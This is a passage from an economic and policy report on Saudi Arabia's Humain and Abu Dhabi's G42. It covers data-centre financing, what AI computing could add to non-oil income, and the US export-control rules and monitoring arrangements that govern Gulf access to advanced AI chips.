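The October expansion is small by comparison but better supported, because 50 MW of the 84 MW is for an American customer. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) does not name the customer. The venture with AMD and Cisco has also moved beyond announcements. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported its expansion in August and said that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch this year. Humain can turn to AMD if Nvidia's chips are scarce, but this would not help if Washington refused licences.

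Humain's loans of November 2026 show that it expects the next delay to come from grid power. The National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state body chaired by the economy minister, agreed to lend it up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW, about 40 times as much as those chips will use.

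That order makes technical sense because power lines take years to build, while chips lose value quickly and are best bought when a building is ready for them. But the state risks paying for connections that nobody uses. Nebius's 50 MW is a sign of real demand, but it would use only a twentieth of the new grid capacity. Infra's published rules require a borrower to have customers for at least half of a project, under contract or in advanced negotiation, before the financing closes. That rule will limit the waste if Infra applies it to a company that belongs to the same state.

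### The limits of the Public Investment Fund

The PIF has about $900 billion in assets, but it cannot spend most of them because much of the money is in Saudi companies and unfinished developments that it could not sell quickly. For new projects it depends on cash and assets from the government, loans, and investment earnings. The government is running a deficit, and Aramco cut its total dividends from $124 billion for 2024 to about $85 billion for 2025, which reduced the income of both the state and the fund. *HUMAIN prepares to go public* (Martin, 2026) describes a cash squeeze and falling returns at the PIF, and reports that the fund is pressing the companies it created to rely less on state money.

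The PIF has already cut back other projects. In its 2024 accounts it reduced the value of its giant construction projects by about $8 billion, or 12 per cent. It has scaled back The Line, the 170-kilometre linear city at Neom, and in January 2026 it suspended work on the Mukaab, a 400-metre-high cube planned for a new district of Riyadh. Data centres suit a fund in this position better than a new city does, because Humain can build them in stages, stop after any stage, and start collecting rent as soon as the first hall opens. The work at Oxagon also gives part of Neom a new purpose.

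At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 3 GW would cost $90 billion, a tenth of the PIF's assets. Tenants may buy their own chips, which would lower Humain's share considerably. But Aramco's cash and Infra's loans together come to about $3.3 billion, less than 4 per cent of the $90 billion, and all of it comes from state-controlled companies or bodies.

Humain is therefore looking for private investors. It wants to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a fund that would build data centres, and Amin has begun hiring a team to prepare a sale of shares. He said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would provide permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper. He also thought the timing was a problem, because investors would be buying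 shares during construction, with most of the spending still to come.

A New York listing would require Humain to publish audited accounts and name its main sources of revenue. Cerebras revealed its dependence on G42 in such a filing. Investors could see how much Humain earns from foreign customers and how much from Aramco, ministries and other parts of the state. A ruler who cared only about control would avoid this scrutiny, so the plan is some evidence that Humain's commercial aims are genuine. Soliman suggests Humain may also want outside investors because American shareholders could help it keep its access to American chips.

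Humain is investing in other companies while raising money itself. It put $3 billion into xAI, more than Aramco is now paying into Humain, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. It also plans a global venture capital fund of $10 billion or more. Amin said Humain doesn't do "passive investments", and Hancock reports that it will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom.

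That condition separates Humain from MGX, which buys shares in promising companies without asking them to move to Abu Dhabi. An investor interested only in returns would not reject a good company because it had no use for a Saudi data centre. Humain accepts a narrower choice of investments to bring work and customers to the kingdom, as the domestic explanation would predict. The condition also makes demand for Humain's data centres harder to judge, because a start-up that rents computers from its own shareholder may be paying with that shareholder's money. In 2025, for example, Humain led a $900 million funding round for the American video company Luma AI, which agreed to become a customer.

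### One prince and one company

Mohammed bin Salman controls Humain, its main funder and its regulator, much as Tahnoon bin Zayed controls their counterparts in Abu Dhabi. But Tahnoon shares power with his brother Mansour and his nephew Khaled, and the president can overrule all three. In Saudi Arabia only King Salman ranks above the crown prince, and he has left the programme to his son.

The organisations differ as well:

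| Task | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and cloud | G42 and its subsidiaries | Humain |
| Shares in foreign AI companies | MGX | Humain and the PIF |
| Language models | TII, MBZUAI and G42's Inception | Humain, with ALLaM from SDAIA |
| Rules for AI | The AI council that Tahnoon chairs, and federal bodies | SDAIA |

The Saudi arrangement is slightly more complicated than the table suggests. KAUST, a strong research university, also works on AI, and private companies such as DataVolt build their own data centres. But no Saudi company rivals Humain across all of its businesses.

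Because Saudi Arabia has put its AI businesses in one company, Humain can offer a foreign partner land, electricity, investment and customers in a single contract, and it does not pay two teams to build competing Arabic models. But failure in one business can spread to the others. If Humain's data centres stood half empty, it would have less money for models and investments. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, MGX could keep its shares in Anthropic even if G42's campus failed. Competition between TII and MBZUAI also gives Abu Dhabi a second opinion on technical choices, whereas Saudi Arabia has to get one from foreign consultants or suppliers.

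The financial gap between the two countries may be narrowing, because G42 is also looking for outside capital. Hancock reports that its executives have held early talks with American companies about selling a majority of its shares. Such a sale would end Abu Dhabi's formal control of its main computing company. Saudi Arabia has so far kept Humain in state ownership, moving its shares from one state owner to two.

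The crown prince is 41 and expects to be king, so Humain is less likely than G42 to lose its patron to a change in the ruling family. It is more exposed to a change in his own priorities. He also chaired Neom, gave it years of attention and announced The Line himself, but the PIF still cut the project when money ran short.

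## Whether AI reduces dependence on oil

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could earn money from AI by renting out computing power, making other industries more productive, and owning shares in foreign AI companies. These routes benefit different people and would diversify the two economies to different degrees.

### Three routes to income without oil

When G42 or Humain rents computers to a foreign customer, the rent counts as an export of services and adds to non-oil output, while the chips count as imports when they arrive. But gross domestic product (GDP) does not subtract depreciation, so it overstates the gain from chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

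Productivity gains are spread across the economy. A bank that uses AI to process loans with fewer staff pays a software supplier, often a foreign one, and keeps the rest of the saving as profit or passes it on to customers. Statisticians would record more non-oil output per worker, but the state receives only a small part of the saving, because the UAE taxes most companies' profits at 9 per cent.

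Some of the largest reported gains so far are in the oil industry. Alexander reports that Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, estimated that AI created $500 million of value for it in 2023, and that Aramco gave a figure of $1.8 billion for 2024. One of the most valuable uses is mapping reservoirs so that engineers know where to drill. These gains raise the profit on each barrel but do not reduce dependence on oil.

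A wealth fund's returns on foreign shares come from the companies' customers, or from investors who later buy the shares at a higher price. These returns are not part of the Gulf state's GDP, because the companies produce abroad. Dividends count towards national income, while an unrealised gain appears only in the value of the country's foreign assets.

The returns can be very high. Mubadala and the American firm KKR bought CoolIT, which makes liquid cooling for data centres, in 2023 and sold it in 2026 for $4.75 billion, a return of 15 times their investment. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues, however, that two decades of Gulf investment in Silicon Valley brought little technology or productive capacity home. Shares in foreign companies can therefore replace some of the state's oil income without changing what the country produces.

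### What a 1 GW data centre keeps at home

Rent is a poor measure of what a data centre is worth to its host country, because much of the money goes abroad again. A simple formula removes those payments:

yearly value kept at home = rent − (imported equipment ÷ its life in years) − export value of the energy used − other payments abroad

A Gulf state company that owned a data centre with 1 GW of computers, including the computers themselves, could collect roughly $12 billion to $14 billion a year in rent at American prices. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, assume about $12 billion per gigawatt, or $3 an hour for each chip, and estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft around $14 billion. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which Digitimes describes as 4.5 GW for an average of $60 billion a year, works out at about $13 billion per gigawatt. Tenants in the Gulf might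 want a discount for the risk of attack.

Computing hardware is the largest cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of computers costs $44 billion to install, with $30 billion going to the hardware and $14 billion to the building, power systems and land. If the hardware lasts five years, the country uses up $6 billion of imported equipment per gigawatt each year. Per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling, the installation cost is closer to $30 billion, which matches the price of Stargate UAE.

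Energy costs much less. Epoch AI assumes that data centres draw, on average, 71 per cent of the power their computing equipment can use. If cooling and other systems add 30 per cent, the site consumes about 8.1 terawatt-hours a year. A gas plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn about 55 trillion British thermal units to supply it. At an export price of $10 per million units, that gas is worth roughly $0.6 billion. The formula uses the export price because Gulf governments sell gas to power stations well below the market price, and this discount makes a data centre look more profitable than it is for the country.

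Other payments abroad are harder to estimate. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites figures from the investment firm Bernstein that put generators, transformers, backup power and cooling at about 19 per cent of the total cost, and the Gulf imports much of this machinery. Some of the money also goes to foreign builders. MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026) reports that an Egyptian and an Indian company won a contract to build a data centre in Riyadh. If $9 billion of the $14 billion goes abroad and the building lasts 15 years, that is $0.6 billion a year. Assuming another $0.4 billion a year for foreign maintenance, software and staff, the total is $1 billion a year. This estimate is rough, but doubling it would matter less than shortening the life of the chips from five years to four.

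With these figures, the country keeps 12 − 6 − 0.6 − 1 = $4.4 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the rent and on how long the equipment lasts:

| Yearly rent | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion ($2 per chip-hour) | −$3.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $12 billion ($3 per chip-hour) | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| $14 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.4 billion | $8.1 billion |

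The seven-year column is generous, because tenants will pay less for old chips once faster ones are available. Rents can also be much higher for a while. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that large amounts of capacity available at short notice can rent for up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. But SpaceX lets customers cancel such contracts with 90 days' notice, so a government cannot plan public salaries around that price.

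GDP would rise by much more than the country gains. Rent of $12 billion, less about $1 billion for energy and maintenance, would add around $11 billion to output, two and a half times the $4.4 billion that stays in the country. That $4.4 billion is not all profit, because the state has tied up $44 billion to earn it. Invested abroad at 5 per cent, the $44 billion would earn $2.2 billion a year, half as much, with no need to find tenants.

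### How that compares with oil

Saudi Arabia exported roughly $220 billion of oil in 2024, and the UAE's oil and gas exports were worth about half as much. The $4.4 billion equals 2 per cent of Saudi oil exports or 4 per cent of the Emirati total. At $80 a barrel, a country would earn the same by exporting 150,000 more barrels a day for a year, and producing those barrels costs the Gulf states very little.

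If Humain reaches its target of 1.9 GW of computing capacity by 2030, about $8.4 billion a year would stay in Saudi Arabia, compared with roughly $180 billion of state oil revenue in 2026. Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus looks more important. If Emirati companies owned all the computers, it would keep $22 billion a year in the UAE, equal to a fifth of the country's oil and gas exports.

They probably will not, because the terms reserve the capacity for American cloud companies and other approved providers. If the tenants bring their own chips, Abu Dhabi earns rent only on the building and its power supply. Epoch AI calculates that an owner needs about 13 per cent of a building's cost each year to recover the investment with a normal return. On a cost of $14 billion, that is $1.8 billion a year, of which about $1 billion would stay in the country. The whole campus would then bring in around $5 billion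 a year, less than 5 per cent of oil and gas exports. But Abu Dhabi would avoid the risk of owning outdated chips.

### Who gets the jobs

A data centre takes thousands of workers to build but few to run. Meta, for example, promised about 500 permanent jobs at its data centre in Louisiana, which it plans to expand beyond 2 GW. Even if a Gulf site needed 500 people per gigawatt, each permanent job would require an investment of $88 million.

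G42 and Humain do not appear to publish how many of their data centre staff are citizens. The foreign share of private-sector workers in the Gulf monarchies ranges from 78 per cent in Oman to 99 per cent in Qatar, according to figures that Alexander cites. If data centres hired in the same proportions, nationals would get 5 to 110 of the 500 jobs. Saudi employment quotas or security rules could raise that number, but Humain's entire 1.9 GW would still offer only about 950 permanent jobs. Unemployment among Saudis is 7 per cent, or around 280,000 people if the citizen labour force is about four million.

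AI will affect far more jobs in the offices that use it. Arafeh (2025), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 47 per cent of work activities in the UAE are at risk of automation. Alexander argues that Gulf societies can cope better than most, because many of the people who lose their jobs will be migrants who then have to leave. That would be painful for the migrants, but the money they now send home would stay in the country unless employers spent it on foreign software. He also warns that citizens hold many of the clerical government jobs most exposed to AI.

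### Cooling and water

Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which data centres in the Gulf must remove even when summer temperatures reach around 50°C. The ratio of a data centre's total power consumption to that of its computers averages about 1.8 in the region, compared with 1.54 worldwide. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.14 for American data centres that specialise in AI, many of which cool their chips with liquid instead of air.

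At a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.8, the 1 GW data centre in the example would consume 11.2 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 7.1 at a PUE of 1.14. The extra electricity is worth a few hundred million dollars a year, which is small compared with the cost of chips. It is a bigger problem for the power grid, because cooling demand peaks on summer afternoons, when households also run their air conditioning. New data centres should be much more efficient than the regional average, which includes many older sites.

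Zalayat warns of a vicious circle in which data centres need water for cooling, desalination plants need energy to supply it, and the emissions add to warming. Desalination, however, would add only about 0.6 per cent to a data centre's electricity use. Cooling by evaporation uses about 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, or some 31 million litres a day for a gigawatt site at the same 71 per cent load, and a modern desalination plant needs about 3.5 kilowatt-hours to produce 1,000 litres. The more serious risk is a breakdown at a desalination plant, which would leave the data centre competing with households for water. Closed cooling systems reduce that risk but usually need more electricity.

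### What the non-oil figures leave out

The UAE's non-oil sectors produced 71 per cent of GDP in 2010 and 75.5 per cent in 2024, according to the IMF (2025). Tourism, finance, manufacturing, construction, property and trade all contributed. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Quarterly Economic Review* (2026) reports that the non-oil economy grew by 6.8 per cent in 2025 and the whole economy by 6.2 per cent. The war has interrupted this trend. TradeArabia reports that the IMF expects tourism, transport, trade and property to slow the economy in 2026, while oil production rises after the UAE's departure from OPEC. Oil's share of output could therefore grow again while Abu Dhabi is opening its AI campus.

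Saudi Arabia's record non-oil share of 57.7 per cent is a similarly incomplete measure of diversification. The IMF (2026) expects non-oil growth to fall from 4.2 per cent in 2025 to 2.6 per cent in 2026 before recovering to 4.5 per cent in 2027. Oil still accounts for 69 per cent of exports, so the kingdom has diversified its production more than its exports.

Much of that production also depends on oil money. When the government uses oil revenue to pay for a railway, the builder's work counts as non-oil output, and so do the meals and flats its employees pay for. If oil revenue fell for good and the government cut its spending, this output would shrink too. According to Riyadh Daily's summary, the IMF found that government spending and capital projects supported domestic demand. Even Dubai, which has little oil, needed a $10 billion rescue from Abu Dhabi in 2009.

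Economists measure dependence on oil with the non-oil primary deficit, which is government spending, excluding interest, minus all revenue except oil revenue. Saudi Arabia's was 23.3 per cent of non-oil GDP in 2025. The IMF expects it to fall to 20.9 per cent in 2027, which would be slow progress.

AI projects can make the non-oil figures look better without reducing this deficit. The PIF and Aramco pay for Humain's data centres largely with oil money, but the construction counts as non-oil activity. When Aramco rents computers from Humain, its payment also counts as non-oil output. Foreign tenants are better evidence of diversification. Humain's unnamed American customer and Nebius would together take up to 100 MW, although Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the Nebius agreement as preliminary. At $12 billion a year per gigawatt,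 100 MW would earn $1.2 billion a year, or less if the tenants bring their own chips.

### How much AI could add to output

The UAE's official forecast of $91 billion from AI by 2031 is about a sixth of current output. For the whole Middle East and North Africa, Arafeh cites an estimate of $320 billion by 2030 and calls such forecasts speculative. The accounting firm PwC published the same regional total in 2018, with AI contributing nearly 14 per cent of GDP in the UAE and about 12 per cent in Saudi Arabia. PwC compared economies with and without AI and included extra spending on better products. It built its model years before ChatGPT, so the result rests on assumptions about a technology that hardly any companies were using. Consultancies also sell advice on AI, so they benefit when governments expect a lot from it.

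Other economists start from individual tasks. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the labour cost it saves on each, and then by labour's share of total costs. The IMF compares two such estimates of the rise in productivity over ten years. Daron Acemoglu assumed for the United States that AI would take over 4.6 per cent of tasks and save 27 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed for rich countries that AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks, would be profitable in half of them and would save 40 per cent. With a labour share of 57 per cent, the method reproduces both results:

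Acemoglu: 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8%

Most of the tenfold difference between the two estimates comes from the share of tasks they assume AI will affect. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, because AI agents have since begun to carry out long assignments that earlier systems could not. But neither estimate describes the Gulf, where migrants' low wages make replacing them less profitable. The IMF's managing director has suggested that AI could raise the Gulf monarchies' non-oil GDP by up to 2.8 per cent, which is between the two estimates.

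Even at the higher estimate, AI would barely change the non-oil share of the UAE's output. If AI raised non-oil output by 6.8 per cent and oil output stayed the same, that share would rise from 75.5 to 76.7 per cent. The official forecast is more than twice the higher estimate, so it must include substantial new business as well as efficiency gains.

Foreign investment might provide some of that business. The IMF finds that when foreign direct investment in the UAE rises by one per cent of GDP, non-oil productivity rises by about 1.6 per cent, with the strongest effect after two years. It attributes the gain partly to competition and to local firms learning from foreign managers. Those benefits are likely to be smaller for a data centre with a few hundred staff than for a bank or factory, so AI investment may not raise productivity as much.

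### Whether computing power is a new kind of oil rent

Critics can argue that computing power would give Gulf rulers another source of rent rather than a different kind of economy. Zalayat writes that the rulers themselves present AI as a way to preserve welfare and subsidies once oil income declines. Income from a data centre largely fits the rentier model, since foreign companies pay, a few hundred people do the work, and a state company collects the money. The business also depends on cheap energy and foreign technology.

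Computing power is in one respect a worse source of income than oil. An oilfield can produce for decades after the main investment, but the owner of a 1 GW data centre has to spend another $30 billion on hardware every few years to keep its tenants. High rents also encourage companies everywhere to build more, and a large surplus of computing power would drive prices down. OPEC members can try to support the oil price by producing less, but Gulf data centre owners will have too small a share of the world's computing power to do the same.

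Alexander makes the most detailed case for the Gulf's advantages, beginning with cheap electricity. The price recently agreed for a Saudi solar project was 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI uses an American average of 8.34 cents. For a 1 GW data centre using 8.1 terawatt-hours a year, the difference is almost $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate of the full yearly cost in the United States. The true saving would be smaller, because solar plants need batteries to supply power at night.

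Getting electricity quickly is worth more to a data centre than getting it cheaply. Opening six months early earns it $6 billion in extra rent, about as much as cheaper power would save it in ten years. Alexander argues that Gulf governments can provide land, permits and power stations faster than American states, where local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects, but the record so far does not show that the Gulf builds faster. Khazna took about 19 months to construct the buildings for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. In the United States, xAI built a 300 MW data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI found that the large American sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt.

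Construction may be cheaper in the Gulf. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the value of one building contract at $1 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for everything except the computing hardware is $14 billion per gigawatt. But the contract may exclude land and some of the power supply, and chips cost about the same everywhere.

The Gulf's location helps with services that need fast responses, such as live translation or guiding a driverless car. Undersea cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data, and users in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia get faster responses from a data centre nearby. The gain in speed makes little difference when a chatbot takes several seconds to answer, and none when a company is training a model.

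The strongest part of the reply is that if AI makes Gulf factories, hospitals and banks more productive, the benefits will outlast any particular data centre. Abu Dhabi's TAMM app already combines nearly a thousand government services. Alexander thinks AI could also help the region develop advanced manufacturing despite its shortage of skilled workers. The IMF's figures on skills are less encouraging. Between 2016 and 2024, workers in the UAE reported AI engineering skills on LinkedIn at only 0.725 times the global average for the same occupations. The country ranked 35th out of 174 on the IMF's 2023 AI preparedness index.

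But companies do not need a data centre in their own country to use AI. A Saudi hospital can rent AI services from Europe unless the law requires patient data to stay in the kingdom, and even then it needs only a tiny fraction of a gigawatt. Adoption and skills are therefore good reasons to spend on training and on helping local firms use AI, but they do little to justify campuses that mainly serve foreign tenants.

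The IMF recommends that the PIF choose its investments more selectively and give private companies a larger role. For Humain, that would mean building data centres only as fast as customers outside the Saudi state sign up for them. Both countries can limit their losses this way if rents fall, but it would not protect them if Washington refused to license the next generation of chips.

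## What the United States and the Gulf states exchange for AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023. It has gradually eased the restrictions, much further for the UAE than for Saudi Arabia. In exchange, Abu Dhabi has removed Chinese equipment and accepted American monitoring, and both countries have promised to invest vast sums in the United States. G42's executives have also discussed selling a majority of the company to American owners.

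### Huawei and Microsoft, 2023–2024

Under US export law, Group D contains countries to which the United States restricts particular kinds of sensitive goods. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on advanced AI chips, until then aimed mainly at China, to much of Group D. American officials feared that Chinese companies would otherwise get the chips through third countries. The extension covered the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which were in Group D because of older concerns about missile technology. From then on, Nvidia needed a BIS export licence to supply these chips to buyers in either country.

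The United States wanted G42 to cut ties with China, above all with Huawei, a US-blacklisted technology company that had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware and take responsibility for the safety of any data that American partners shared with it.

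Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Microsoft's cloud. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), Microsoft gained a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The American and Emirati governments backed the contract with a binding agreement that Microsoft called the first of its kind.

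G42 gained capital and a respected partner, but no general permission to import chips. The United States had removed Huawei from G42, the UAE's leading AI company, without giving up its control over exports. Microsoft did obtain licences. It disclosed in 2025 that, under the Biden administration, it had brought chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the UAE for its own data centres.

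### The Diffusion Rule and the agreements of May 2025

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could import unlimited chips, countries such as China could import none, and most others, including both Gulf states, faced a cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply and as Trump began his tour of the Gulf. *American National Security for Sale*, a critical report by the opposition Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate that dropping the rule let the UAE receive three or four times as many chips as before.

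The caps were gone, but the 2023 rules still required approval for each sale to either country, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out. The regulations also still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips. BIS does not enforce it outside certain groups of countries, but a future administration could revive it quickly.

During the tour, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The draft agreement on 500,000 Nvidia chips a year also dates from that week. The UAE had promised in March to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It now also agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Matching the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $150 billion. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion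 of investment, and Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Humain.

The UAE received other favours that spring. At the end of March the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which checks foreign purchases for security risks, approved G42's investment in the chip maker Cerebras. In May the Treasury announced a faster procedure for investors it already knew, which the UAE had long lobbied for. Both decisions took effect, while the large numbers of chips and dollars were still only promises.

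### 35,000 chips each and a monitoring system

The first large approvals took another six months. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department first pressed the UAE to act on its investment pledges, and that officials elsewhere in the US government worried about sending sensitive technology there. On 19 November 2025, the department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, under strict security and reporting conditions.

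*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the decision came a few hours after Trump hosted Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum in Washington. The crown prince had raised the Saudi pledge to almost $1 trillion the day before. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered about 6 per cent of that number. G42 had sought 100,000 a year and got about a third of that.

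G42 made its next concession in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's undersecretary for economic growth, told a congressional hearing that the company would build a "common operating picture" of its computing clusters in the UAE. American officials would use it to check that nobody was using the clusters in breach of US export rules. Helberg called the system unprecedented and thought other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain, might adopt it.

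The Senate Democrats object that G42 is helping to set the standard by which the United States will judge it. Their objection would be weaker if American inspectors could collect the data themselves instead of relying on G42 for it.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Group D to Group A:5, which includes South Korea, India and most of Europe. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. BIS gave political reasons for the change, including decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It also praised the country's export controls.

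The UAE's move to Country Group A:5 would normally have freed buyers there from the chip licence requirement, but BIS wrote a special clause to keep it and then exempted a list of approved buyers. It did the same with Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception that lets American companies export many military and dual-use goods without individual licences.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Approval expires |
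|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to treat applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS adds them | Only if BIS adds them | Not applicable |

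The recipient and every end user must be on the list. A ministry can import chips for itself, but it cannot hand them to an unapproved contractor. Approval of the eight American companies extends to their subsidiaries. The entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud, and Core42 has a separate entry. The G42 entry does not mention Khazna, which builds the data centres, or Presight, which works with the Abu Dhabi police. Other US restrictions on dangerous uses and blacklisted customers still apply to everyone.

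Companies can apply to BIS to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense and Energy Departments no part in the decision, although both normally help review export licences.

The change also covers goods unrelated to AI. For example, an American company can now take a controlled drone to an Emirati arms fair under an exception previously unavailable to it. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) adds that buyers on the list will have to make fewer compulsory filings to CFIUS when they invest in American businesses. That could help G42 as an investor as well as a buyer of chips.

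BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year. The number is small because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Officials could previously delay such an order by not answering the application, but now they would have to change the rule. However, BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public consultation, and it could withdraw the exemptions the same way.

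### Turning G42 into an American company

G42 and Core42 have 270 days from the date the rule took effect, until 6 April 2027, to become American companies. BIS explains that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to stay on the list. The binding part of the rule is stricter because it ends both companies' approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so even a completed change of ownership would need a further American decision. Egan and colleagues give the deadline as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April.

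BIS does not define "US company". Whether G42 counts as one could depend on where it is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns most of its shares. According to Just Security, Emirati officials reportedly promised that Americans would own most of G42. The day after the rule's publication, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

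Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW, the options include bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and no final decision had been made. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported separate talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI. A sale could therefore raise money as well as secure the supply of chips.

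Setting up a new American company might be the smaller concession for Abu Dhabi. The company could own the chips and rent them out, while Abu Dhabi kept the rest of G42. Microsoft and Silver Lake already hold minority stakes in G42, but these have not made G42's approval permanent. BIS would have to decide whether to accept a company that is legally American but owned by Emiratis.

Even Microsoft and Google can import chips into the UAE without a licence only while BIS keeps them on the list, so TNW goes too far in comparing American ownership to turning a licence into a property right. American ownership would give US authorities more access to the company's records and managers. The new owner would still need land and electricity from Abu Dhabi and would be subject to AI rules set by a council that Tahnoon chairs.

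The deadline gives G42 a reason to import chips early, since the expiry stops new deliveries but does not require the company to return chips it already has. Its stockpile would be limited, because the two finished buildings at the campus have room for about 100,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each, and American tenants will want part of that space. Buying early could therefore delay the need for a sale but not remove it.

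### What Saudi Arabia has been offered

Saudi Arabia remains in Group D, and Humain still needs licences for advanced chips. The approval for 35,000 GB300s is the largest specific permission Humain has received. The Saudi government signed a Strategic AI Partnership with the United States in November 2025, but it did not exempt any Saudi buyer from the licence requirement.

Hancock reports that Humain and Nvidia's latest plan is to install about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with the larger deliveries from mid-2027. Humain may not need new permission for this project if it has not used up the 35,000 chips already approved, but it would need permission if the later deliveries involved a newer generation of chips.

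The July rule has made Saudi Arabia a less convenient location for American companies. xAI can now bring chips into the UAE without a licence, but still needs one for the 500 MW data centre it plans with Humain in Saudi Arabia. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that a rule favouring one partner over the others can last.

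Several differences could explain the gap. According to TNW, The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began. He could also offer to change G42's ownership, while the crown prince has kept Humain in state hands. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes the UAE as relying wholly on American chips and Saudi Arabia as keeping warmer relations with Chinese companies. Because the UAE differed from Saudi Arabia in all these ways, it is unclear from the outcome which difference mattered most to Washington.

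### Money promised and chips delivered

The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is far too large to be met through AI investment alone. It amounts to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output. The total is more than four fifths of the combined assets of Abu Dhabi's three largest funds, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Mubadala and L'imad. MGX's first fund, at $49 billion, would cover 3.5 per cent of the pledge if MGX invested all of it in the United States. To reach the total, the UAE would probably have to count loans, partners' money, ordinary purchases or the reinvestment of assets it already holds in America.

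Trade minister Thani Al Zeyoudi said in July 2026 that the UAE was ahead of schedule, TNW reports. That claim is hard to check without a list of which investments count. BIS wrote in the July rule that Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States was already worth more than $1 trillion. Direct investment normally means owning at least a tenth of a company. Japan, the largest direct investor by official American figures, had about $820 billion at the end of 2024, so BIS's figure almost certainly includes other holdings or money the UAE has only promised.

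Some investments are easier to confirm, such as MGX's shares in American AI developers and its part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centers. But buying existing data centres does not obviously meet the promise to build or finance new ones on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus.

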